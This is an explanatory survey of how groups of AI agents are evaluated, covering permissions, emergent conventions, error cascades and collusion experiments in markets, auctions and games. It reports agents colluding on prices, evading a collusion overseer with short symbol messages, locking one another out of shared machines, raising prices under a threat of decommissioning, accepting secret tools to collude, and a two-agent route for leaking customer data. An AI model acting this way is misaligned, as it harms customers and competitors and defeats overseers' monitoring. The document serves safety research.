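# Evaluating groups of interacting AI agents under the permissions they would have in deployment

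## Groups of agents, their permissions, and what an evaluation of them measures

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act over many steps. A tool is a function the agent can call to act outside its own text, for instance to run a command, send an email or place an order. Companies increasingly deploy agents alongside other agents in shared code repositories, markets and message systems. A group evaluation tests what several agents do together. Evaluators look for rules that the agents develop among themselves, coordination against the people they work for, and errors or bad conduct that spread from one agent to another. The results depend heavily on what the agents can do, and test agents often have very different powers from deployed agents. This mismatch became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills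 worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### What an agent may do

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide an agent's loop into three repeating steps: the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through a tool, and observes the result. The harness is the program that keeps the loop running. It turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it may stop at certain points to ask a person for approval. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The distinction between model and harness matters for permissions because the model by itself can only write a request. The harness, the operating system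 and the service receiving the request determine whether it is carried out.

A permission set is the full list of what an agent may read, write, run, spend and delete, whom it may message, and which actions need a human's approval. Here is an invented but ordinary one, for a coding agent that maintains the checkout page of an online shop. (A repository is the store of a project's code and its history; a branch is a separate line of work inside it.)

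| | Without asking | After a person approves | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the repository; write on its own branch | Merge into the main branch; delete files outside its working folder | Read customer records or stored passwords |
| Commands | Run the tests and the build | Install a new software package | Use administrator rights |
| Network | Read public documentation | Contact any other site | Upload company code |
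| Messages | Post in the team's channel; write to two review agents | Email staff outside the team | Email customers |
| Spending | $20 of computing time a day | Up to $200 a day | Pay with the company card |

The list follows least privilege, the security rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. A sandbox would normally enforce part of the "never" column. It is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. The middle column depends on a person reading the requests.

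Agents form a group as soon as one of them can affect what another does or knows. They may do this through messages or through a shared resource, meaning anything that more than one agent can read or change, such as a repository, a queue, a cache or a message board. A company can therefore have a group of agents without setting out to build one. In consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents across business functions. Agents still interacted through documents, calendars and codebases that several of them used, and coding tools already started worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

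### Norms, collusion and cascades

A norm is a rule of conduct that most agents in a group follow and expect others to follow, though no one outside the group imposed it. In many offices, for example, whoever takes the last of the coffee makes the next pot, though no manager wrote that rule. Agents working in a repository might similarly come to leave alone any file that another agent edited last. That norm could be useful, but a norm of approving one another's changes without reading them would be much worse.

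Collusion is coordination, agreed or tacit, that serves the agents' goals at the expense of a party whose rules or interests they were meant to respect. A familiar example is two petrol stations at the same crossroads that never undercut each other. Software can collude too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that after German stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. Nobody observed an agreement, so the case for collusion rests on the margins. Intent is a poor criterion for tacit collusion because the evidence is typically of this kind.

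A cascade is the spread of a belief, error or behaviour from agent to agent, each adopting it because others did. For example, diners choosing between two unknown restaurants pick the fuller one, which makes it fuller still for the next passer-by. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file under the list's name while looking for it. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real, so the error could spread without anyone sending a message. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

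Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent groups by whether the designers want cooperation and by how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to act together. Conflict occurs when agents whose objectives only partly overlap fail to cooperate. The term covers any outcome that could be improved for some agent without making any other agent worse off, so it includes a depleted fishery as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation that the designers did not want, such as between competing sellers. Wholly opposed objectives leave no room for desirable cooperation, because whatever one agent gains another loses.

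Norms and cascades are not separate categories in this scheme. Norms appear mainly as a remedy for miscoordination, and the spread of errors is a "risk factor", a mechanism that can lead to failure whatever the agents' objectives are. An evaluator therefore cannot count a norm as a failure just because it emerged. The norm must also have broken someone's rule or hurt someone.

### Why tests of single agents can miss all this

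Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current AI systems are developed and tested in isolation. Their driving experiment shows how that can mislead. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Each convention is correct in its own country, so testing each model separately by its country's rules would not reveal a problem. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Forty simulations is a small sample, but the difference is large enough that more are hardly needed.

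Another kind of problem arises when agents behave alike, because behavior that is reasonable for one agent can cause trouble when many do it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Checking the queue often would be reasonable for an agent that had it to itself, but together these agents flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

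Neither of these is a cascade, although either could look like one in a log. The 18 agents may have acted alike without copying each other, because the same model tends to produce the same output in the same situation. An evaluator can distinguish a shared tendency from a cascade by running the agents separately and then together. If the behaviour is equally common when they run separately, the agents share a tendency, but if it becomes common only when they can see one another, it is spreading.

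Tests of single agents are still useful. A tester can surround one agent with scripted peers and measure how readily it goes along with them, which gives some indication of how fast an error could spread. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson grants that such tests might in theory draw out the same worrying behaviour from one agent. But he argues that they cannot show how a larger group would develop or what it could do, because safety properties that every member has may not hold for the group, and the group may have abilities that no member has. The argument is strongest for norms and collusion, which need at least two agents.

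### A leak that takes two agents

A group of agents can likewise do things that no single agent in it is permitted to do. Suppose a company runs two agents. Agent A may read customers' mail but not send anything outside the company. Agent B may send mail outside but not read what customers write. Both may read and write files in one shared folder. The company intends customers' mail to stay inside.

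1. A customer complains about a late parcel and includes her home address. Agent A reads the message.
2. Agent A saves a summary in the shared folder, address included, so that others can follow the case.
3. Agent B has to write a weekly note on common complaints for an outside marketing agency. It opens the folder to look for material.
4. Agent B pastes the summary into the note and sends it.

Each agent stayed within its own permissions at every step, but the customer's address left the company. Neither agent could have done this alone, and the two could not have done it together without the folder or some other channel between them.

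An agent's granted permissions are what its owner meant it to be able to do, and its effective permissions are what it can actually do, alone or through other agents. Agent A's granted permissions exclude sending customers' details outside, but it can effectively do so through B. The folder made this possible, although neither agent's mail permissions changed. A least-privilege check applied to one agent at a time would have passed both.

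The disclosure in this example requires no bad intent. *Agents That Know Too Much (2026)*, a survey of privacy in agents, calls this kind of disclosure composition, meaning that individually harmless contributions add up to a violation. The survey rates composition as the outcome most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. The agents could also use the same folder less innocently. If Agent A left a note there asking B to forward the summary, and B took the note for a legitimate instruction, B would be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a party that uses its permission on behalf of another that lacks it.

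*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make this exact. It fixes an outcome, here "text from a customer's mail reaches an outside address", and looks for the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are sets of participants that can bring about the outcome but could not if any member were removed. The only such set here is {A, B}, and there would be none without the folder. If the company gave A the right to send mail outside, {A} would suffice.

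Chen and colleagues give the example of a bank in which a case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it. Making a payment also requires two participants, and in this case the requirement is a safeguard. In the leak, the second participant checks nothing and only supplies the missing permission. So the number of participants an outcome requires is not by itself a measure of safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate participant, however carelessly it reviews.

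They applied the method to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI), using a list of 599 outcomes such as reading a credentials file. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, 597 of the outcomes were possible. The agent could bring about 318 alone and needed the user for 279, so the average number of participants per outcome was (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.47. Full Access mode added only two outcomes, but it let the agent bring about all 599 without the user, so the average fell to 1.

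OpenCode's planning mode bars its lead agent from the ordinary file editor, but the agent can still use the command line and hand work to other agents that edit files. The planning mode and the ordinary building mode allowed the same 537 outcomes, and a single agent could reach each of them. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of allowed outcomes there fell from 552 to 76. Adding agents did not necessarily add checks. For example, helpers that a Codex agent starts inherit its permissions.

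These figures count the outcomes that are reachable in particular versions of the software, not how likely or harmful those outcomes are. If the researchers overlooked a route, the true number could be higher. The figures still show that an agent's effective permissions can't be inferred from the name of its mode.

### Three ways a test's permissions can be unrealistic

A test may grant agents too few permissions. In many experiments, they can only write text or make moves in a game. Anthropic had between three and eight agents set prices in a simulated market, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. This is good evidence that the agents tend to coordinate prices, but weaker evidence of what they would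 do in a real shop, where an agent might also be able to change stock records or alert a manager. Missing permissions can hide both harmful actions and actions that would limit harm, so the test may understate or overstate the risk.

Other tests give agents permissions that no deployed agent has. Hammond and colleagues cite a war game in which language models controlled eight nation-states, and all five models in the study escalated, even from neutral starting conditions. No government has given a language model control of a state, so the escalation rate does not apply to any deployment. Administrator rights are a more debatable case. Anthropic gave three agents contradictory orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, on a machine where they could revoke one another's access. Many runs ended with one agent locking the others out. Some companies may well give their agents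 such rights, but agents without them could not lock each other out this way.

The hardest mismatch to spot is a permission that is written the same way in the test and in deployment but has a different effect. A test agent may have a mail tool that reports every message as sent but delivers none, so the agent gets no replies. The effect of an approval requirement can also differ. Chen and colleagues note that human approvers accept most of the requests they see, so in deployment "needs approval" is fairly close to "allowed", but in a test with a strict simulated approver it is close to "forbidden". The company in the mail example could copy both permission sets exactly into a test and still miss the leak if it gave each agent a private folder. Conversely, a flaw in the sandbox can let agents do more than the testers think.

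Unrealistic surroundings, such as a mailbox from which no reply ever comes, can also lead an agent to believe that someone is testing it. This belief, whether or not it is correct, is called evaluation awareness. An agent that behaves better when it believes it is being tested would make the group look safer than it is.

A test with realistic permissions can still have flawed statistics or unreliable labels. The basic unit for its statistics is the run, one complete execution of the group evaluation. Thirty agents in one run are not thirty independent observations, because they influence one another. The logs of a long run may also be more than people can read, so evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that reads the logs and labels what the agents did. Reid and colleagues warn that such a judge may make the same mistakes as the agents or defer to them.

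The kinds of evidence about agent groups differ mainly in what the agents are permitted to do. In closed experiments with games and conversations, agents can do little beyond talking and making moves, so the experiments are easy to repeat. In laboratory tests on shared machines, agents use real tools inside a sandbox. Long-running trials sometimes give them live accounts. Incident investigations examine what permissions allowed in practice, but nobody can rerun an incident with one setting changed. Surveys and published documents mostly record the permissions owners granted, which can differ from what the agents are able to do, as the shared folder shows.

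## Experiments on how agents form conventions and rules

Most closed experiments on norms study conventions, the simplest kind of norm. A convention is a shared way of doing something when another way would have worked just as well, such as driving on the left. Because no option is better, agents can't reach agreement by each working out the right answer. They agree either because they influence one another or because they all favored the same option from the start, and much of the research tries to distinguish these two causes.

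### The naming game

In the naming game, pairs of players try to say the same word without conferring. Researchers played it with simple programs and human volunteers long before they tried language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, ran it with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the standard version, 24 agents built on the same model choose among ten letters:

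1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets the rules, the ten letters in random order and a record of its last five rounds: what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it won or lost. At the start the record is empty.
3. Each agent names a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

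The prompt describes a two-player game and instructs each agent to maximise its own points. It doesn't mention a larger group, and agents earn no points for group-wide agreement. The groups still settled on a single letter with all four models. With every model except Llama 2, this happened by about population round 15 (one population round is as many pairings as there are agents). Groups of 200 took about as many population rounds.

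In a version of the experiment with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched in their first round repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had not matched switched 97.3% of the time. A letter that is slightly more common by chance therefore produces more matches, so agents repeat it more often, until it replaces the others.

Some letters won far more often than others over many runs, though each should have won about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced its source in the game with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with empty records chose M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance, so a test of one agent with an empty record would not have found the bias. By their third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time because they responded differently to records that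 were mirror images of each other. After failing to match with M and then Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. This difference gave M an early lead, which then grew because agents tended to repeat choices that had succeeded.

The researchers also tried to overturn conventions that a group had already settled on by adding a committed minority of agents that always name the other letter. In comparable experiments with people, a minority of about 25% was enough. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67%, a majority, for Llama 2. Overturning a convention took more committed agents when it was the letter that the model's groups tended to favour. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

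The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, so it amounts to a single agent. Those agents also remembered only three rounds instead of five, which makes the comparison between models rough. Still, the range is so wide that an evaluator can't assume that any fixed percentage of compromised agents is safe.

### How the number of agents changes the outcome

Much the same team later varied the size of the group and replaced the letters with pairs of words such as "her" and "his" (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*). Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For instance, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

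Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To simulate such large groups without calling a language model for every move, the researchers recorded in a table the model's probability of choosing each word for each possible memory, then had simulated agents draw their choices from it. The results closely matched direct runs where the researchers compared the two. However, the method only works if an agent's possible situations are few enough to list in a small table, and an agent with a repository and a mailbox has far too many.

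In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. They gave half the agents in each group one meaningless opinion and the other half another. One agent at a time then saw a list of all the others' opinions and stated which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

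For nearly all the models, a single formula described the chance that an agent would pick the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group. If 60 of 100 agents hold that opinion, m is (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Agents choose at random when β = 0. An agent facing that 60–40 split joins the majority about 60% of the time when β = 1 and about 77% of the time when β = 3.

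The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up, so the researchers could use results from physics. A lasting majority forms only if β is above 1, and the group reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tried. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000 agents.

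These critical sizes may not reflect anything social. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes them to how models read long lists. In its analysis, agents recognise a large majority at any group size but get worse at spotting a narrow one as the list grows. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation and found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. Giving the agents the totals instead of the list could settle the matter. If the limit comes from reading long lists, it should then disappear, and it would hardly apply to deployed agents that can run a command to count votes.

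Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the experiment left out memory, reward, unequal information and practical consequences. The experiment shows that agents copy majorities, which could help a norm form. But an agent without memory has no basis for expecting the others to keep to their choice, so the agreement is not itself a norm.

### Did the models already know the game?

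Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the naming game shows conventions forming spontaneously. They object that the program narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, so it is trivial that the agent repeats it. Their main objection is that the models' training data probably includes the scientific literature on such games, so the agents may simply be reproducing published results.

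To check, they showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. The models less reliably predicted that everyone would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the memory rule is a standard part of the naming game. The rule explains why a pair that has just matched would match again, but not how the whole group settles on one letter when different pairs first match on different letters. They also asked several models whether the game involved a single opponent or a population, and every answer was a single opponent. A model that assumes a single opponent would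 advise players to keep naming the first letter that produced a match. If all the agents did so, different letters would stay in use and the group would never agree. Agents that were reproducing a known outcome also would not give up a settled convention because a few others kept naming a different letter.

This reply is a strong answer to the idea that the models replay the ending of a familiar experiment, but a weaker answer to the narrower claim that each agent takes its rule of thumb from training. When asked, the models recommended repeating a successful choice, and the Llama 3.1 agents did almost exactly that after their first round. The group's agreement could then be a real product of the interaction even if each agent's habit came from training. This is less of a problem for an evaluator than for a sociologist, because deployed agents have the same training. It becomes a problem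 if agents recognise the game in the test but don't recognise the corresponding situation in deployment.

Asking the models whether they recognise the game can't settle the dispute, since a model may recognise it and still respond only to what happens in it. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, or looking inside the model for signs of recognition. A new game would help only if the two explanations predicted different behaviour in it. For example, a label could stop earning points after a pair has matched on it three times, and the agents would have to discover this from their scores. Agents relying on the usual advice would keep choosing the label that last worked, while agents responding to experience would switch labels and might develop a shared order for using them.

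The experimenter should also give some agents shuffled records from other groups. The model's own biases explain the agreement if these agents choose the same labels as agents in a real group, while the interaction explains it if the winning label depends on what happened in each group. Neither paper reports a test like this.

### Sharing a lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tried to reduce the same problem by hiding the payoffs. Their agents share a lake, and each has an interest in catching more fish than the lake can sustain if everyone does the same. A round has four parts:

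- **Harvesting.** Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch depends on that effort and on how many fish remain. It also has to eat a fixed amount, and it starves if its stores run out.
- **Individual punishment.** An agent sees what a few others did and may punish one of them, at a cost to itself.
- **Social learning.** It sees how well others are doing and may adopt the approach of the more successful ones.
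- **Group decision.** Each agent proposes a rule in ordinary language. The agents vote, and everyone receives the winning rule before the next round.

The fish then reproduce. At the slower of the study's two growth rates, in a hypothetical lake that can hold 1,000 fish, 500 remaining fish would add 50 before the next round, but 100 would add only 18. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, so overfishing can reduce both the current stock and the number of fish added later.

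The agents receive neither these formulas nor a table of payoffs, so they have to infer the consequences of their actions from their catches, the punishments and other agents' results. Gupta and colleagues argue that people rarely know their exact payoffs either, and that models may have memorised good strategies for games that state them. Hiding the payoffs doesn't fully solve the memorisation problem, because a shared fishing ground is a familiar example of overuse and some agents start with beliefs that favour restraint, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations".

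The researchers compared seven models, with ten runs per condition and at most 50 rounds per run. When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. When fish grew back quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30 rounds. The rules that agents proposed also differed by model. DeepSeek-R1 agents soon adjusted their target for effort and later cautiously raised it, but GPT-4o agents hardly changed theirs.

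A run counts as collapsed when the lake runs low or when the first agent starves. Some altruistic groups built on smaller models starved because they caught too little, so survival time does not measure restraint.

The researchers also ran the game without voting, social learning, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all conditions. Social learning alone helped little, perhaps because agents imitated whoever had just made the biggest catch. Groups that began with selfish beliefs lasted 38 rounds with voting alone, sometimes longer than groups with both. GPT-4o groups were an exception, lasting only about 17 rounds with voting alone. A stated rule can therefore improve cooperation more than watching successful neighbours does, though not for every model.

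### How to tell that a group has a norm

Convergence, meaning how many agents behave the same way, is the easiest thing to measure. In the tests with committed minorities, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned once 95% of recent pairings matched. Gupta and colleagues converted each agent's stated rule into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. Claude Sonnet 4 groups were very uniform by this measure but did not last longest in the lake simulation, so agreement on a rule doesn't make it a good one. Convergence also doesn't show that agents expect anything of each other. In Anthropic's test, for example, the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name had converged without any norm.

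A convention that persists through a complete change of members is better evidence. An experimenter could replace the agents one at a time with new ones that have empty memories, until none of the originals is left. If the convention survives, the newcomers probably learned it from the group. They might also have chosen it without any influence, so the experimenter would need to compare them with new groups that have no history. Neither the naming-game study nor the commons study ran this test, and Gupta and colleagues leave it for future work. Experiments with committed minorities instead test whether a convention withstands agents that refuse to learn it.

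Sanctions come closest to showing expectations, because an agent that accepts a loss to punish a violator is treating the rule as binding on others. The 50-point loss in the naming game doesn't count, because the program imposes it automatically on both partners. Punishment in the lake is better evidence if agents punish rule-breakers more often than they punish others. Someone independent would have to label the violations, because the rules are written in ordinary language and the agents interpret them themselves.

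In a simulation with simple programmed agents, Gupta and colleagues found that cooperation broke down faster once they disabled punishment. With language models, they removed voting and social learning but did not test removing punishment by itself, so their results don't establish that sanctions held the language models' norms in place. Google DeepMind's experiment with a swarm of 100 agents also involves norm enforcement, but it belongs with the laboratory tests on shared computers.

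### Rules that cost nothing to break

None of these agents has tools. In the naming game, they are permitted only to reply with a letter. Agents at the lake can fish, punish, propose rules and vote. An agent that breaks a norm loses some points or, at worst, its place in the simulation.

In a shared repository, an agent that ignored a norm about merging changes might have its work deleted or its access revoked. That could strengthen norms, because agents would have more to lose. But real work would also give agents reasons to break norms, such as a deadline they could meet only by skipping a review. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger. In the naming game, it also doesn't matter to anyone which letter the agents settle on, so the results are weak evidence of whether agents would keep to a convention that broke their owner's rules.

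## Experiments on collusion in markets and games

When sellers settle on a high price, their customers pay more, whereas agents in a naming game harm no one by settling on a letter. Markets also suit experiments on collusion because economists can calculate the prices sellers would charge if they competed and if they acted as one company.

### Price competition and the collusion index

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them $10. A hundred customers buy one unit each from whichever shop is cheaper, and none will pay more than $20. If both shops charge $20, they split the customers and make a profit of $500 each. A shop that cuts its price to $19 attracts all the customers and makes $900. The other shop then has a reason to go below $19, and the price falls until it reaches about $10, the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge $20, which is the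 joint-profit price.

The collusion index shows where an observed price lies between the two:

index = (observed price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price)

The index is 0 when sellers compete fully and 1 when they charge the monopoly price. If the competitive price is $10 and the monopoly price is $20, an observed price of $17 gives (17 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.7.

Two shops that compete every day can keep the price at $20 if each expects the other to respond to a price cut. A shop that charges $19 earns $400 more that day, but if its rival charges $10 from the next day on, the shop earns $500 less on every later day. If the rival does nothing, the shop gains every day by undercutting. Collusion is explicit when the sellers state an agreement and tacit when they coordinate without one.

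### Removing the private channel

In Anthropic's August 2026 pricing experiment, every seller had a wholesale cost of 10. In the first round, one agent used a private channel to warn that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. The agents soon agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, agents still matched prices through the public listings.

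This experiment tests the agents' permissions as well as their motives. The agents could no longer message one another, but they could still post prices and read their competitors' prices, which is enough for tacit collusion. Forbidding a pricing agent to contact competitors therefore does not prevent it from coordinating with them. Hiding the agents' listings from one another would be a stricter test, but few real shops could hide their prices from competitors without also hiding them from customers.

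The price matching is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreement on minimum prices. Shops that have competed all the way down to $10 also charge the same price, and agents built on the same model may choose the same number without reacting to one another. Anthropic doesn't report price levels for this game, so the results can't be converted into a collusion index. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the game or which models it used.

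### Would anyone punish a price cut?

A high index wouldn't settle the matter either, according to Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They reserve the word collusion for high prices that sellers enforce, meaning that a seller who undercuts the others loses money because of their response. To find out whether this would happen, they force a price cut:

1. The program saves a running market, including each agent's history and notes.
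2. It makes two copies that will use the same random draws.
3. In one copy, it replaces an agent's price with one that is 10% lower, for a single round.
4. It runs both copies and compares the rival's prices.

For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the program cuts one seller's price to 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy with the cut but 1.81 in the other, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. In this market, customers don't all switch to the cheapest seller, and even without collusion, a seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would match between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut. Evidence of enforcement therefore requires a larger response and a loss for the seller whose price was cut.

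Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rivals. Agents whose rival copied their last price learned to keep prices high, while agents whose rival often undercut them learned to match its cuts. The researchers then paired each agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pairs charged twice their cost, had price indices of about 1.17 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when one agent in a pair was forced to cut its price, the other ignored the cut if it had trained against the copying rival, so the cut was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, so it lost money.

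Prices alone could not distinguish these pairs, which call for different remedies. A new seller would have good reason to undercut agents that never respond to price cuts, but not agents that match every cut, so in the first case prices might fall without intervention. The enforcement was fragile, however, since it appeared in only four of nine training runs and small cuts were still profitable.

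Enforcement was rarer among models given instructions but no special training. Tran and Yu found it in only one of nine pricing setups, with GPT-5.2, which reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Other models often priced high because they misread the numbers in their prompts. For example, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when every amount of money was multiplied by ten, a change of scale that should not have affected it.

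These results weaken an influential earlier explanation of why pricing agents charge high prices, though they don't cast doubt on the high prices themselves. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and identified worry about price wars as one cause. Part of their evidence was that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent whose instructions made only the current round count, so it had no reason to punish a rival. They also found that agents often wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when tested.

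The forced price cut can miss collusion, because a seller might ignore a single round of undercutting and punish only repeated cuts. Some researchers instead measure regret, the amount an agent could have gained by choosing differently.

### Messages and pressure in an auction

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used agents as buyers as well as sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, each seller named an asking price and each buyer made a bid. The program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was high enough. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price.

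The experiments varied whether sellers could message one another and whether sellers were under pressure. An overseer agent could score their messages for collusion, and its highest score permanently limited all sellers to five characters per message. In other sessions, a message from the company's chief executive warned each seller that it would be "decommissioned" if it did not maintain healthy profit margins. All these sellers were built on GPT-4.1.

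| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and executive's warning | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and warning | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 |

Sellers that could send messages asked for higher prices, and a model judge that read their reasoning found more attempts at coordination. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain, because the intervals overlap. Sellers with messaging also earned less on average, which means they made fewer sales. Evaluations therefore need to measure attempts to collude separately from whether collusion is profitable.

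The overseer lowered prices, but some sellers adapted to the five-character limit by sending symbols such as a downward arrow. A limit on message length is a weaker restriction than it looks if agents only need to communicate "up", "down" or "stay". Once the executive's warning was added, the overseer had almost no effect on prices.

If $100 is the joint-profit price, the warning alone produced an index of 0.63. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers, who all received the same warning, may have raised their prices independently, so this result doesn't establish collusion. The $90 benchmark is also debatable. Five sellers would accept $80 and five buyers would pay $100, so everyone can trade at any price in between, and $90 is a fair split of the gains rather than the only competitive price.

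The choice of model mattered less than the warning. In a separate comparison, average prices were $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mix of the two. These intervals also overlap.

### Offering agents a secret advantage

An agent may also be offered a new permission. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept one that helped them collude. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples that stop growing if the river gets too polluted, and they can temporarily freeze one another.

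The program offered an agent either a private channel with one other player or secret strategic hints for the pair. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool became available only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Because each tool needed two willing agents, these refusals also limited the other models. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but its private channel opened in only 30% of cases and its hints became available in 3%. For the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. One refusing model can thus block many alliances, though the protocol makes this easier by letting each agent invite only one partner, whereas a deployed agent could ask another.

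The refusals also depended on how the offer was worded. Zeng and Rudzicz tested six versions, including a neutral one that still described the private, exclusive access but didn't call it unfair. With the neutral version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Someone trying to recruit an agent into a scheme would have no reason to call it unfair, so the refusals of the standard offer are limited reassurance.

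To see what agents did with the tools, the researchers ran full games with four small open-weight models. In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel promised in about 74% of their messages not to challenge each other. The rate at which they challenged other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. The corresponding hints explicitly told partners not to challenge each other, so the games with hints show agents following advice to collude more than devising their own collusion. The researchers did not run full games with the larger models, which include all those that refused the standard offer.

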